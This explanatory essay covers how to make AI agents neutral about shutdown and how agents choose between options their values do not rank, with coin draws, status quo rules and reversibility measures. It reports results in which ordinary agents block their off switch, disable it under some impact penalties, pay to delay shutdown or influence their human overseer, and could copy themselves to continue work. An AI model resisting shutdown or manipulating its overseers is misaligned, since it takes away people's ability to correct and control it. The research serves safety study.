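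Suppose an agent expects to score 10 if it is switched off early and 30 if it is switched off late, with even odds. It could give up 1 point to block the off switch, which would raise the chance of a long life to 90%. An ordinary maximiser blocks the switch because that raises its average score from 20 to 27. A neutral agent compares the unweighted sums, 10 + 30 and 9 + 29, and leaves the switch alone. The same rule has the agent take Hare's bonus, since a bonus at every length raises the sum. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) compare an agent that broke this rule to someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it.

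The argument works only if the agent has to give something up to resist shutdown. If the agent could block the switch without giving anything up, the two sums would be equal and the rule would not forbid doing so.

#### The reward scheme

Ordinary training tends to produce agents that always do the same thing in the same situation. If an agent can always tell what state it is in, some policy without randomness is at least as good as any other. The researchers therefore hide information from the agent. Their scheme, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), trains the agent in small grids where it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown.

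1. The agent plays the same grid many times, without being able to observe or remember which lengths it chose before.
2. Each time, it earns the value of the coins it collects divided by the most it could have collected in a life of that length. A perfect short run and a perfect long run therefore both earn 1.
3. The trainer multiplies this by λ raised to the power a − (i − 1)/k. Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, i is the number of the current run, and k is how many lengths are available.
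4. The training algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more over the whole series.

With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, if the first four runs were all long, the reward for a fifth long run is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81, and the reward for a short one by 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23. Varying the length earns more reward, but the agent can't alternate because it doesn't know what it did before. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much reward as that length allows. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy under the scheme behaves this way.

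#### What the experiments found

The researchers score the agent on usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality runs from 0 (the agent always chooses the same one) to 1 (it is equally likely to choose either).

Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents that store a separate policy for each situation instead of using a neural network. In their main grid, agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.199 on neutrality and 0.936 on usefulness, while agents trained with DReST scored 0.995 and 0.900. They also tested what happens if the trainer can't equalise the rewards for short and long lives. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times the other. This result is weaker than it sounds, because neutrality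 is measured as entropy, and an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time already scores 0.5.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved on to neural networks and tested them on 200 new grids. With two standard training algorithms, the DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while the ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents also scored higher for usefulness, at 0.742 with both algorithms, compared with 0.667 and 0.635 for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that randomness kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids. The researchers also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. Over 1,000 new prompts, it chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times, and it never chose a bad option. In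 a separate test, where the model could lengthen its run by influencing its human overseer, it did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained on the ordinary reward.

The team's later post, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports results for two larger language models trained on 2,048 prompts about many kinds of task. The models then faced 500 prompts of a type they had not trained on, in which they could make a late shutdown more likely. Doing so always raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length, so a neutral model should refuse.

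| Measure | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying is the likeliest answer | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The fall in the second row is good evidence that the training taught more than choosing at random, since general randomness would have moved both models towards 0.5. But 0.297 is still well above zero. A model that sampled its action with that probability would pay at least once in five independent opportunities about 83% of the time. It could avoid this by always taking its most likely answer, but then it would no longer make the random choice between lengths that the theory requires.

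The control tests had mixed results. Qwen was close to indifferent when influencing shutdown didn't lower its score, as the theory predicts. Llama still tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. In the discussion under the post, one commenter concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create other agents to carry on its work, but adds that exact copies would also be neutral and that the agent would not give up anything to keep the copying secret.

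#### The price of neutrality

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that a neutral agent gives up value it could have gained from a longer run. Suppose a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers one worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button to get the long run and collects 4, while a neutral agent averages 3. If the long run offers 100, the neutral agent averages 51, and the loss has no upper limit. The neutral agent still gets the maximum usefulness score, because that score compares each run only with others of the same length.

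The article compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes: you will either go to jail or not, and either way you would be better off with the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument leaves out that paying affects whether you go to jail, and the neutral agent similarly leaves out that its button affects how long it can work.

Cullen and colleagues know that expected coins would be a more natural measure of usefulness, but they avoid it because it rewards the preference for longer lives that they are trying to remove. Both sides agree that this approach has a drawback but disagree about whether it is worth accepting. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that an agent that cares what people want may prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop once someone asks it to, as a dog may drop food on command. Thornley designed POST for agents that turn out not to care what people want.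 How much the drawback matters also depends on who controls the agent's running time. If humans decide when to switch it off, they can leave a useful agent on.

These experiments show that developers can train a model to randomise in a controlled way, which models don't otherwise do well. They don't show that the agent should toss a coin in the leak case, because the gap there comes from the company's own values and nobody designed it for safety.

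### Why a language model should not toss the coin itself

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, reports a test in which models acted as a security patrol. On each request, the model had to inspect one of four servers, and the prompt told it to select each with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit it. The researchers repeated the request in 1,024 independent calls and calculated how often an attacker who knew the resulting frequencies would succeed by attacking the least inspected server. The attacker would succeed 75% of the time against a truly even choice, 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The last two models each almost never inspected one of the servers.

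The models understood the task but could not carry it out. When Gu and colleagues asked for random digits, statistical tests rejected an even distribution for every model they reported. Changing the order of a list changed which items a model chose more often. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not remove the bias. Later stages of training may be partly responsible. OLMo3-7B-Think assigned 69% of its probability to a single digit, while the base model from the same family assigned less than 14% to any digit.

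Letting the models write code helped less than one might expect, because the code usually called a standard random number generator without setting a seed, the number from which the generator starts. In the test environment, every fresh run appeared to start from the same seed and gave the same answer. Telling the models to take the seed from the clock worked well for Gemini 3 Pro but less reliably for older models, and draws made at almost the same moment could still be biased.

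The models did much better when the researchers supplied the random number, so the difficulty is in producing randomness rather than using it. Given a number between 0 and 1, versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters or more correctly used it to choose among ten digits with equal probability.

An agent that says it tossed a coin may thus be applying a hidden ranking. If it patches 95% of the time, the log will show "random" even though the company's customers are in effect subject to a policy of patching. The near-even splits after DReST training don't remove this worry, because the team read the probabilities of the labelled answers directly, and a model that reasons first may settle on an answer before it reaches the labels.

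The agent should instead leave the draw to an ordinary program:

1. Before the draw, the agent records the options and their probabilities, for example A from 0 up to 0.5 and B from 0.5 up to 1.
2. A random number generator outside the model supplies a number. Gu and colleagues suggest a tool that keeps track of its state between calls, so that separate requests don't restart it from the same point.
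3. The program, not the model, looks up which option the number selects.
4. The log stores the case, the options, the probabilities, the number and the result.

The agent should set the probabilities before it sees the random number, because otherwise it can get any result it likes. The log also lets the company check the draws. In 100 fair tosses, 60 or more heads come up only about 3% of the time, so 75 patches in 100 draws would be strong evidence of a fault.

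### One draw per case

If the agent chooses at random, nobody can tell the hospital whether its service will be up tonight. But if the agent flips a fair coin for each of 100 leaks, it will patch between 40 and 60 of them about 96% of the time. That may satisfy an insurer or a regulator, but a customer who has to plan for one night would be better served by a fixed rule, even an arbitrary one. Whoever decided to use the coin and set the odds is still responsible for the result.

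Nobody can talk a fair coin into landing heads, which protects the agent against slanted descriptions and pressure. The weak point is that people can ask again. If the agent draws afresh for each request, a supplier who wants the patch can repeat the request until he gets it. His chance of getting A at least once in n tries is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ:

| Requests | Chance of getting A at least once |
|---|---|
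| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 3 in 4 |
| 3 | 7 in 8 |
| 10 | 1,023 in 1,024 |

The agent should make one random draw per case, store the result under the incident's number, and give the same answer to everyone who asks, however they word the question. It should abandon the drawn option only if new facts show that another is better under every admissible weight. If any change to the available options triggered a new draw, the supplier could get one by proposing a new option. Keeping to the draw also prevents the money pump that Danan found for agents that randomise at every step.

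Someone can also cheat by adding options before the draw. If every undominated option gets an equal chance, the supplier can propose two more patches, each slightly better than A on one value and slightly worse on the other. With three patches and one shutdown, the chance of a patch rises from one half to three quarters. The company can prevent this by assigning the probabilities to kinds of action, half to patching and half to shutting down, before anyone proposes a particular patch.

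## Keeping things as they are

An agent can keep things as they are and change course only for an option that is better under every admissible weight. This status quo rule, discussed earlier as a defence against money pumps, requires neither a random choice nor an available engineer. But it settles a choice only when the current state is worth keeping, and the agent first has to know what counts as the current state.

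### Bewley's inertia

The best-known version of the rule concerns unknown probabilities rather than unsettled weights. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, describes a person who can't put a single number on the chance of an event and uses a range instead. One gamble is better than another if its expected value is higher at every probability in the range. Bewley also assumes what he calls inertia, which means the person accepts a new alternative only if it is better, in this sense, than carrying on as before.

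Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6, and a friend offers a bet that wins $1 if it rains and loses $1 if it doesn't. If the probability of rain is p, the bet's expected value in dollars is 2p − 1, which ranges from −0.4 to +0.2, so they decline. They also decline the opposite bet, whose expected value ranges from −0.2 to +0.4.

In the leak case, weights replace probabilities. An agent already in restricted mode (D) stays there, because patching (A) and shutting down (B) each score lower than D at one end of the range of weights.

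Bewley argues that inertia is consistent with rationality, and that it makes life simpler because people change their plans less often and can ignore many new alternatives. He does not claim that rationality requires inertia, and someone who moved to an unranked alternative could be just as rational.

A person with inertia can miss a gain they could have foreseen, like the agent that refused B and so never reached A+. In one of Bewley's examples, someone borrows against future income without considering that insurance against a bad outcome might become available. When the insurance is offered, they refuse it because buying it is not an improvement at every probability in the range. If they had allowed for the offer from the start, they could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy a little insurance, which would have been better at every probability.

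### When the current state is a bad one

In the leak case, the agent starts out doing nothing (C), and the rule requires it to leave that option. But A, B and D all pass the test, and the rule gives no way to choose among them. Bewley accepts that two people with the same preferences may move from a poor starting point to different undominated options, and that each will then stay with the option they reached.

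Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, fill the gap with a second step. In the version of their model that uses several criteria, a person with a status quo chooses like this:

1. Keep only the options that do at least as well as the status quo on every criterion.
2. From those, pick the option with the highest sum across the criteria.

Without a status quo, the person goes straight to the second step.

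For the leak, the totals at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 can serve as the criteria. Their sums are 12.0 for A, 12.0 for B and 11.8 for D. If the agent starts from C, all three pass the first step, and A and B tie in the second. If the slightly better patch, A+, replaces A, the sum rises to 12.4 and the agent patches. The second step is therefore a complete ranking, equivalent here to fixing w at 0.5, which the company never did. Masatlioglu and Ok mention that other ways of combining the criteria would also work, so someone would have to choose one. That is no problem for a theory of how people behave, but an agent whose values have gaps should ask a human at this point or make a random draw and record it.

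Masatlioglu and Ok also assume that a very bad status quo doesn't affect which alternative people choose. They imagine someone with job offers in Boston and San Diego who will become homeless by declining both. Homelessness is the default, but it seems irrelevant to which job the person should take. Doing nothing is the same kind of default in the leak case.

### What counts as the status quo

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, describe the status quo as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". Someone whose health plan renews automatically keeps it by doing nothing. For an AI agent, doing nothing and maintaining a decision can conflict, but some tests of AI models combine them. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), for example, defines status quo bias both as preferring the current state and as treating inaction as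 the default.

Suppose the engineer on duty has patched the service (A) and set a timer to shut it down (B) at 3:30 unless someone cancels the timer. She usually shuts down leaking services overnight. At 3:00 her shift ends and an agent takes over. Its last instruction, from a manager, was to keep the service up. Its developer's default for leaks of personal data is restricted mode (D).

| Meaning of "status quo" | What the agent does | Result |
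|---|---|---|
| The state of the world at 3:00 | cancels the timer | A |
| Inaction | lets the timer run | B |
| The last instruction | cancels the timer | A |
| The policy of the human previously in the role | lets the timer run | B |
| The developer's default setting | switches to restricted mode | D |

The first two meanings give opposite answers, because the state of the world changes unless the agent acts. Since A, B and D are unranked, the status quo rule supports whichever one the agent takes as its baseline. Bewley's baseline is planned behaviour, which here would probably mean letting the timer run.

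In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) found the same conflict in a simulated restaurant. A dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. When the researchers penalised an agent for making the starting state unreachable, it took the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. When they instead compared the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing, it no longer had a reason to interfere.

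A comparison with inaction also needs a starting time. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken. An agent penalised for departing from that outcome collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues removed this incentive by restarting the comparison at each step, from the state the agent had just reached.

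The starting time also matters in the leak. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the baseline stays at C all night. A+, B and A are all better than C, so colleagues could again lead the agent from A+ through B to A. The rule prevents that loss only if each option the agent adopts becomes its new baseline.

Inaction is not always safe either. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the agent does nothing, the car will probably crash, so continuing to steer as the driver did would be a much better baseline.

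A language model may favour inaction even if nobody has told it to. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, mostly small or older ones, 218 pairs of moral cases. Each pair presents the same choice but reverses what happens if the agent does nothing. In one case, a badly injured deer will keep suffering unless the agent asks a friend to put it down. In the other, the friend will put it down unless the agent stops him. The share of pairs in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6% to 55%.

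Lee and colleagues call this omission bias. However, they selected the cases because a model gave conflicting answers when it played followers of different moral theories, so some of the pairs may be unranked. If the status quo rule takes inaction as its baseline, it requires inaction both times for an unranked pair. The models' answers may then be defensible, although the models' principals never chose that baseline.

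A company can avoid these problems by fixing the baseline before the agent starts work. For the server agent, the company could choose the plan in force at the handover, including any timer that an authorised person has set. The company should specify who may change the baseline and have the agent log every change. It also needs a fallback for cases where carrying on would be dangerous, as with a driverless car with nobody steering.

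### The power of whoever sets the starting point

Once the baseline is fixed, anyone who knows the baseline can predict very well what the agent will do. The hospital that depends on the service can find out in the evening whether it will be up overnight. Knowing only the company's values would not be enough, because they permit several outcomes. Repeated requests also don't change the agent's decision. If the agent starts with the service shut down, it will refuse a supplier who wants the patch, however often the supplier asks, unless the offer improves.

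But an agent that starts at A stays at A, and one that starts at B stays at B. To move it to the other option, someone would have to add more than 0.6 to both of that option's scores. So whoever chooses the starting point gives one option a lead of 0.6, the largest difference between A and B within the admissible range.

People show a similar attachment to what they already have. Masatlioglu and Ok cite an experiment by Knetsch in which about half of the participants chose the first of two goods when they started with neither. Among participants who started with that good, about 90% kept it.

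An interested party can steer the agent toward the option he wants without installing it himself. Suppose the supplier has already applied a mediocre patch that scores 7.2 on service and 4 on privacy. Its totals are 5.28 at w = 0.4 and 5.92 at w = 0.6. Patch A beats it at both ends of the range, but the shutdown and restricted mode do not, because they score only 5.8 and 5.9 at w = 0.6. The rule therefore allows the agent to switch only to patch A, the supplier's better patch, whereas an agent starting from the untreated leak could have shut the service down. The company can prevent this by recording the baseline before outsiders can change anything.

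The order of proposals also matters. If an agent that is doing nothing hears about restricted mode first, it will accept, and from then on it will refuse both the patch and the shutdown. The agent should therefore learn all its options before it leaves a bad state, as long as the delay does little harm.

Websites set starting points too. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 shopping agents built on six models to a simulated grocery store, where each chose one product from each of six categories. Defaults shifted their choices. Setting the models to reason more made them less susceptible to defaults but more susceptible to social influence, so extra reasoning is not a general defence. An agent should not treat an option that a seller has preselected as its own status quo.

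A default can be useful evidence. *On Deciding When to Decide* (Gilboa and Wang, 2017) suggests that if well-meaning administrators make the most common choice the default, an employee who knows little about pensions may do well to accept it. The paper adds that this kind of copying can also lead many people to the same poor choice. How much a default counts as evidence depends on who set it and what they knew. A setting chosen by the company's security team deserves more weight than one chosen by the supplier.

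### Injustice, neglect and settled expectations

The rule can also preserve an unfair arrangement merely because it came first. Suppose the current policy for allocating donated livers disadvantages patients in some regions, and a fairer policy would lead to slightly more deaths overall. If the admissible weights leave the two policies unranked, an agent that follows the status quo rule keeps the current one, just as it would have kept the fairer one if that had come first. To change the policy, the disadvantaged patients have to show that the fairer one is better even at the admissible weight that counts fairness least.

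Neglect can persist in the same way. A region that has never had a transplant centre has no service for the rule to protect, and a plan to build a centre would have to be better than the current use of the money under every weighting of the values.

The usual reply is that people plan their lives around existing arrangements. Patients may have moved to be near a hospital, and hospitals may have hired surgeons for the number of transplants they expect. A sudden change would harm people who relied on the old policy in good faith. Nebel (2015), in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, argues on different grounds that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational, because it can be reasonable to be biased towards keeping valuable things that already exist.

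Neither reply justifies as much protection as the rule gives. Disrupted plans are a real loss, but the agent can include that loss in the new policy's scores. If the disruption is worth 0.2, the agent should lower the score by 0.2 rather than let the old policy win every unranked comparison. Advance notice can also reduce the loss. Nebel's argument may support keeping a good transplant centre, but it gives much less support to keeping a harmful policy whose only merit is that it already exists.

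These objections matter less over one night than over ten years. Staying in restricted mode until morning is reasonable if it prevents repeated switching. For a lasting policy, the company should set a date for people to compare the options again without favoring the current one.

### Doing harm and allowing it

The agent causes harm if it shuts the service down and a hospital loses access to its records, and allows harm if it leaves the service running and private data leak. Many people judge causing harm more severely than allowing it, even when the damage is equal. Some designs for AI agents make a similar distinction. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, measures side effects against inaction at each step, so an agent that does nothing receives no penalty.

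There are good reasons to doubt that the difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it applies to software. A common defence of the difference is that people would have no time for their own lives if they had to prevent every harm they could. On the usual assumptions, a server agent has no private life to protect. Its developers also designed it to choose between acting and waiting, so waiting is as much a result of their design as acting is. Finally, customers whose data leak are just as badly off if the agent failed to stop the leak as if it caused it.

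On the other hand, an agent often has incomplete information, and when it intervenes by mistake it causes harm that would not otherwise have happened. Many copies of the same agent may make that mistake at the same time. People also need to know that software will leave alone what nobody has asked it to manage. An agent that intervened wherever it expected to do some good would be hard to predict and would take decisions away from the people entitled to make them.

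This second group of arguments is convincing about what an agent should be permitted to do, but it does not show that harm matters less when the agent allows it than when the agent causes it. The agent's responsibility for preventing harm should therefore depend on its assigned job. On the servers it looks after, the agent should treat a leak it fails to stop as seriously as an equal harm it causes. If it notices a leak at another company, it should report the leak rather than break in to fix it.

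An agent also cannot treat the later effects of its own actions as harm it merely allowed. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and leaves it open, so that the wind knocks over a vase. To open the door safely, the agent also had to close it afterwards. Similarly, if the agent's own software update caused the leak, letting it continue is part of the harm the agent has done.

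## Preferring actions that can be undone

When an agent's values don't rank two options, it can consider which one it could reverse afterwards. In the leak, it can restart the service after shutting it down (B), but if it patches the service without shutting it down (A), it can't recall the data that leak in the meantime. Records also keep escaping while the agent does nothing, so inaction closes off options here, even though it often seems to leave the choice open. The agent could therefore shut the service down and let someone reconsider in the morning.

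Economists use the term option value for what an agent gains by keeping a later choice open. They developed the idea for decisions about land and investment, where the missing information is usually factual. It also applies to options that an agent's values leave unranked, but only under further conditions.

### Waiting for a fact or for a preference

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates their model with two periods. Development is irreversible and its later benefits are uncertain, but the planner learns them by the start of the second period.

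Suppose developed land will be worth 7 next year, while untouched land is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. A planner who works with averages compares 7 with 6 and favours development. But if the land is still untouched next year, the planner can keep it if it turns out to be worth 10 and develop it if it is worth only 2. That averages 8.5, which is 1.5 more than 7. The planner should therefore wait unless developing a year early brings in more than 1.5. In general,

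option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

where D and P are the later values of developing and preserving, and E is the average. This is never negative, because choosing after learning can't do worse on average than choosing before. The gain from waiting in the off-switch game has the same form.

Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, simply used the averages. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that this leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. His example was a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests.

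*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than most economists recognised, but can fail when people are very reluctant to accept less now in exchange for more later. A hospital that needs its records every night is in roughly that position.

Arrow and Fisher's planner is waiting for a fact, but the agent in the leak may have all the facts and lack only a ranking. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, comes closer to this case. He describes people who choose a set of options now and one option from it later, as a diner picks a restaurant before picking a dish. To them a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, and they may prefer a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with only one of them. Kreps proves that such people choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. They need not actually be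 uncertain, since someone who is sure of having no ranking today could choose the same way.

*Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* (2017) studies an agent with incomplete preferences that follows the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." Under standard assumptions, any gap in the agent's ranking means it never prefers a smaller set of options. This conflicts with wanting self-control. For example, a company may have good reason to remove its agent's permission to delete backups, but an agent that applied the rule to its own permissions would count this as a loss. The agent should therefore use the rule to keep the company's options open, not to preserve its own powers.

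### Shutting down first

Let k be what the company loses if the agent shuts the service down and the principal then decides that it should have kept running. In that case she restarts it and engineers patch it while it runs, so k covers the hours of outage and the work of restarting. Suppose again that she will settle on w = 0.4 or w = 0.6 with equal probability.

| Plan | If she settles on 0.4 | If she settles on 0.6 | Average |
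|---|---|---|---|
| Patch at once | 5.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Shut down for good | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Shut down, then reconsider | 6.2 | 6.4 − k | 6.3 − k/2 |

Shutting down first is worthwhile while k is below 0.6. If k is above 0.6, the engineer would leave the service down, because restarting it would score less than 5.8. Asking her before acting could also gain 0.3, but the data would leak while she thought about it. If the service is already down, she can take her time, although a longer outage increases k.

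The limit on k depends heavily on how likely the agent thinks she is to settle on 0.6. If it puts that probability at p, shutting down first beats patching at once only when k is below 0.6(1 − p)/p, which is about 0.07 at p = 0.9.

Two definitions of option value can give different answers here. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning once the choice has been kept open from the net value of keeping it open. Suppose p is 0.9 and k is 0.1. Once the service is down, learning what the principal wants raises the expected total from 6.22 to 6.29, so learning is worth 0.07. But patching at once has an expected total of 6.32, so the net value of keeping the choice open is −0.03. An agent that shut the service down because the value of learning was positive would be making a mistake.

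### When keeping the choice open is just another trade-off

If reversing a shutdown lost nothing, the agent wouldn't need to know the odds, because shutting down first would beat patching if the principal settled on 0.4 and equal it if she settled on 0.6. But real outages do lose something. At k = 0.2, shutting down first is 0.6 better than patching if she settles on 0.4 and 0.2 worse if she settles on 0.6. Neither plan is better in both cases, so the agent again has two options it can't rank. It can still rule out shutting down for good if k is below 0.6, because a shutdown that the principal will review does as well at 0.4 and better at 0.6.

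The table also assumes that whatever weight the principal later chooses is the right one, since it scores each outcome by that weight. Suppose instead that the right weight is 0.4 whatever she decides. Half the time she will then restart a service that should have stayed down. Even with k at zero, the plan averages 5.9, compared with 6.2 for shutting down for good. If the right weight is 0.6, the plan averages 6.1, compared with 6.4 for patching. The fair coin also averaged 5.9 and 6.1. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 0.3 only if her decision determines the right weight. If she is only guessing at a weight that was already correct, and her guess is no better than chance, the agent might as well toss the coin.

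If nobody will ever settle the question, keeping it open has no value of this kind. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn as the three elements this kind of value requires. If an agent shuts down a service and no one will review the shutdown, the agent has simply chosen B, and it makes no difference to the customers that somebody could have restarted the service.

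### Other reasons to leave the choice open

Even if nobody at the company holds a priority now, someone may commit to one later. If the agent has patched instead of shutting down, that decision will come too late for the records that leaked tonight. This is a reason to shut down only to the extent that a decision is likely, but the company can make one more likely by setting a review date whenever the agent chooses an action because it is reversible.

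Correcting errors gives a stronger reason. Suppose again that the agent hasn't read the logs, so patching may deserve a 7 for privacy (e-mail addresses) or a 1 (passport numbers), with equal odds. It can shut down, read the logs, and bring the service back if it finds only e-mail addresses. The average total for this plan is 7 − w/2 − k/2:

| Weight | Patch at once | Shut down for good | Shut down, then read the logs |
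|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6.8 − k/2 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.75 − k/2 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.7 − k/2 |

As long as k is below 0.6, this plan scores highest at every admissible weight, so the agent no longer faces an unranked choice and doesn't need anyone to settle the weight. An agent is seldom sure of its scores, so this is the best general argument for reversible actions.

Respect for other people's authority is also a reason to prefer the action that can be undone, but it is less neutral than it looks. If the agent patches, the privacy officer can do nothing about records that are already exposed. If it shuts the service down, the product manager can restore it by morning but can't recover the hours lost overnight. Either way the agent decides part of the matter itself, though shutting down leaves more to the product manager than patching would leave to the privacy officer.

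### Measuring what an action closes off

An engineer can list the irreversible effects of one leak. Researchers have also looked for general measures that would let an agent notice irreversible effects nobody listed. They introduced the best-known ones in 2018 and 2019 and tested them in small grid worlds.

Krakovna and colleagues begin with reachability. R(x; y) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. If time doesn't matter, it is simply the highest probability of ever getting there. Earlier methods only checked whether the agent could get back to some baseline state. Any irreversible step then received the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase lost nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability averages over all states instead:

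penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

where N is the number of states and the sum runs over every state s. In one test the agent had to move a box out of its way. With the older penalty it took the short route, which jammed the box in a corner. With relative reachability it took the longer route and pushed the box somewhere it could still be moved.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the most reward that the agent could expect to collect towards that goal after taking action a. Their method, attainable utility preservation, compares an action with doing nothing (∅):

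adjusted reward = R(a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(∅)

Here R is the reward for the task, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Turner and colleagues made the penalty cover gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that expects people to switch it off could greatly increase its abilities by stopping them. An experiment by Krakovna and colleagues supports this choice. When they compared the agent's effects with inaction, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switch, while those penalised for any change left it alone.

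A small version of the leak shows how the measures work. The service is either running or stopped, and the records are either private or leaked, which makes four states. The agent can start and stop the service freely, but nobody can make leaked records private again. The records will leak during the next step unless the service stops. The agent can therefore reach only two of the four states after patching or doing nothing, but all four after shutting down. For attainable utility, each state has one auxiliary goal, worth 1 if the agent can reach that state.

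| Measure | Penalty for patching | Penalty for shutting down |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, compared with the state now | 0.5 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Attainable utility, compared with doing nothing (before multiplying by λ) | 0 | 1 |

The reversible action comes out ahead only in the first row. In the second, patching incurs no penalty because the records would have leaked anyway. In the third, the agent is penalised for stopping the leak because doing so changes what it can still achieve. At λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, a shutdown would reduce the reward by 0.67.

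Comparing an action with inaction works poorly when inaction is itself harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Comparing an action with the current state has the opposite fault, because it can lead the agent to block changes that other people want. In their experiment, the agent took a customer's sushi off the conveyor belt to keep it from being eaten. Similarly, an agent that tried to preserve the current state of the servers might stop a customer from deleting her own account, because nobody could restore it afterwards.

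Relative reachability also leaves out k, which the decision in the leak depends on. The discounted version accounts for how long it takes to return to a state but not for what is lost on the way, which Krakovna and colleagues list as a problem for future work. They also suggest giving some states more weight than others. That would be sensible, but someone would have to say how much a running service counts against private records, and the company has no exact answer.

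Turner and colleagues found that five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour in one of their grid worlds. This is evidence that very different goals depend on many of the same options. But the version of their agent that looked only one step ahead still disabled its off switch. It could still have disabled the switch after waiting one step, so waiting appeared to change very little. Turner and colleagues propose comparing longer sequences of events.

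### What followed

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three limits of attainable utility preservation: someone has to compute all the auxiliary values, there is no principled way to choose λ, and nothing guarantees how often harm occurs. Their method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models, and raises λ after each harmful outcome. This keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. The guarantee offers limited protection against irreversible harm, because a target of 1% still allows one lost database in every hundred decisions. The guarantee also assumes that a cautious enough agent eventually stops causing harm by falling back on its baseline action, which would not be true if the baseline were to do nothing about a leak.

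Other researchers have tried to make agents learn from experience which actions they can undo. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains an estimator to score each state's reversibility from 0 to 1. Labelling the states takes little work, because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a person only has to find the first one in a run. In a run of 1,000 steps, they can find it within about ten checks by testing the middle state and repeatedly halving the range that remains. These labels are too crude for a data leak, because once a single record is out, every later state counts as irreversible, even though the agent could still keep thousands of other records from leaking.

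*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises earlier estimators of reversibility for using one threshold everywhere and for giving the agent no way to undo a bad step. Its method keeps a running estimate of how reversible each action is in each state, based on the K most recent steps, and adds an explicit rollback. If restarting a service takes more than K steps, the agent will treat shutting it down as permanent.

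The newest benchmark, *REVERSAL-BENCH* (September 2026), makes control tasks gradually less reversible. It tests standard learning algorithms, agents that learn to reset their surroundings, several methods designed for safety, and the rollback method from *Learning to Undo*. As reversibility fell, all the safety and self-resetting methods ended up in an irreversible trap. Learned resets worked when the agent had strayed only a little, but failed when no available action could lead out of the trap. Agents that had their surroundings reset for them after each attempt kept learning normally.

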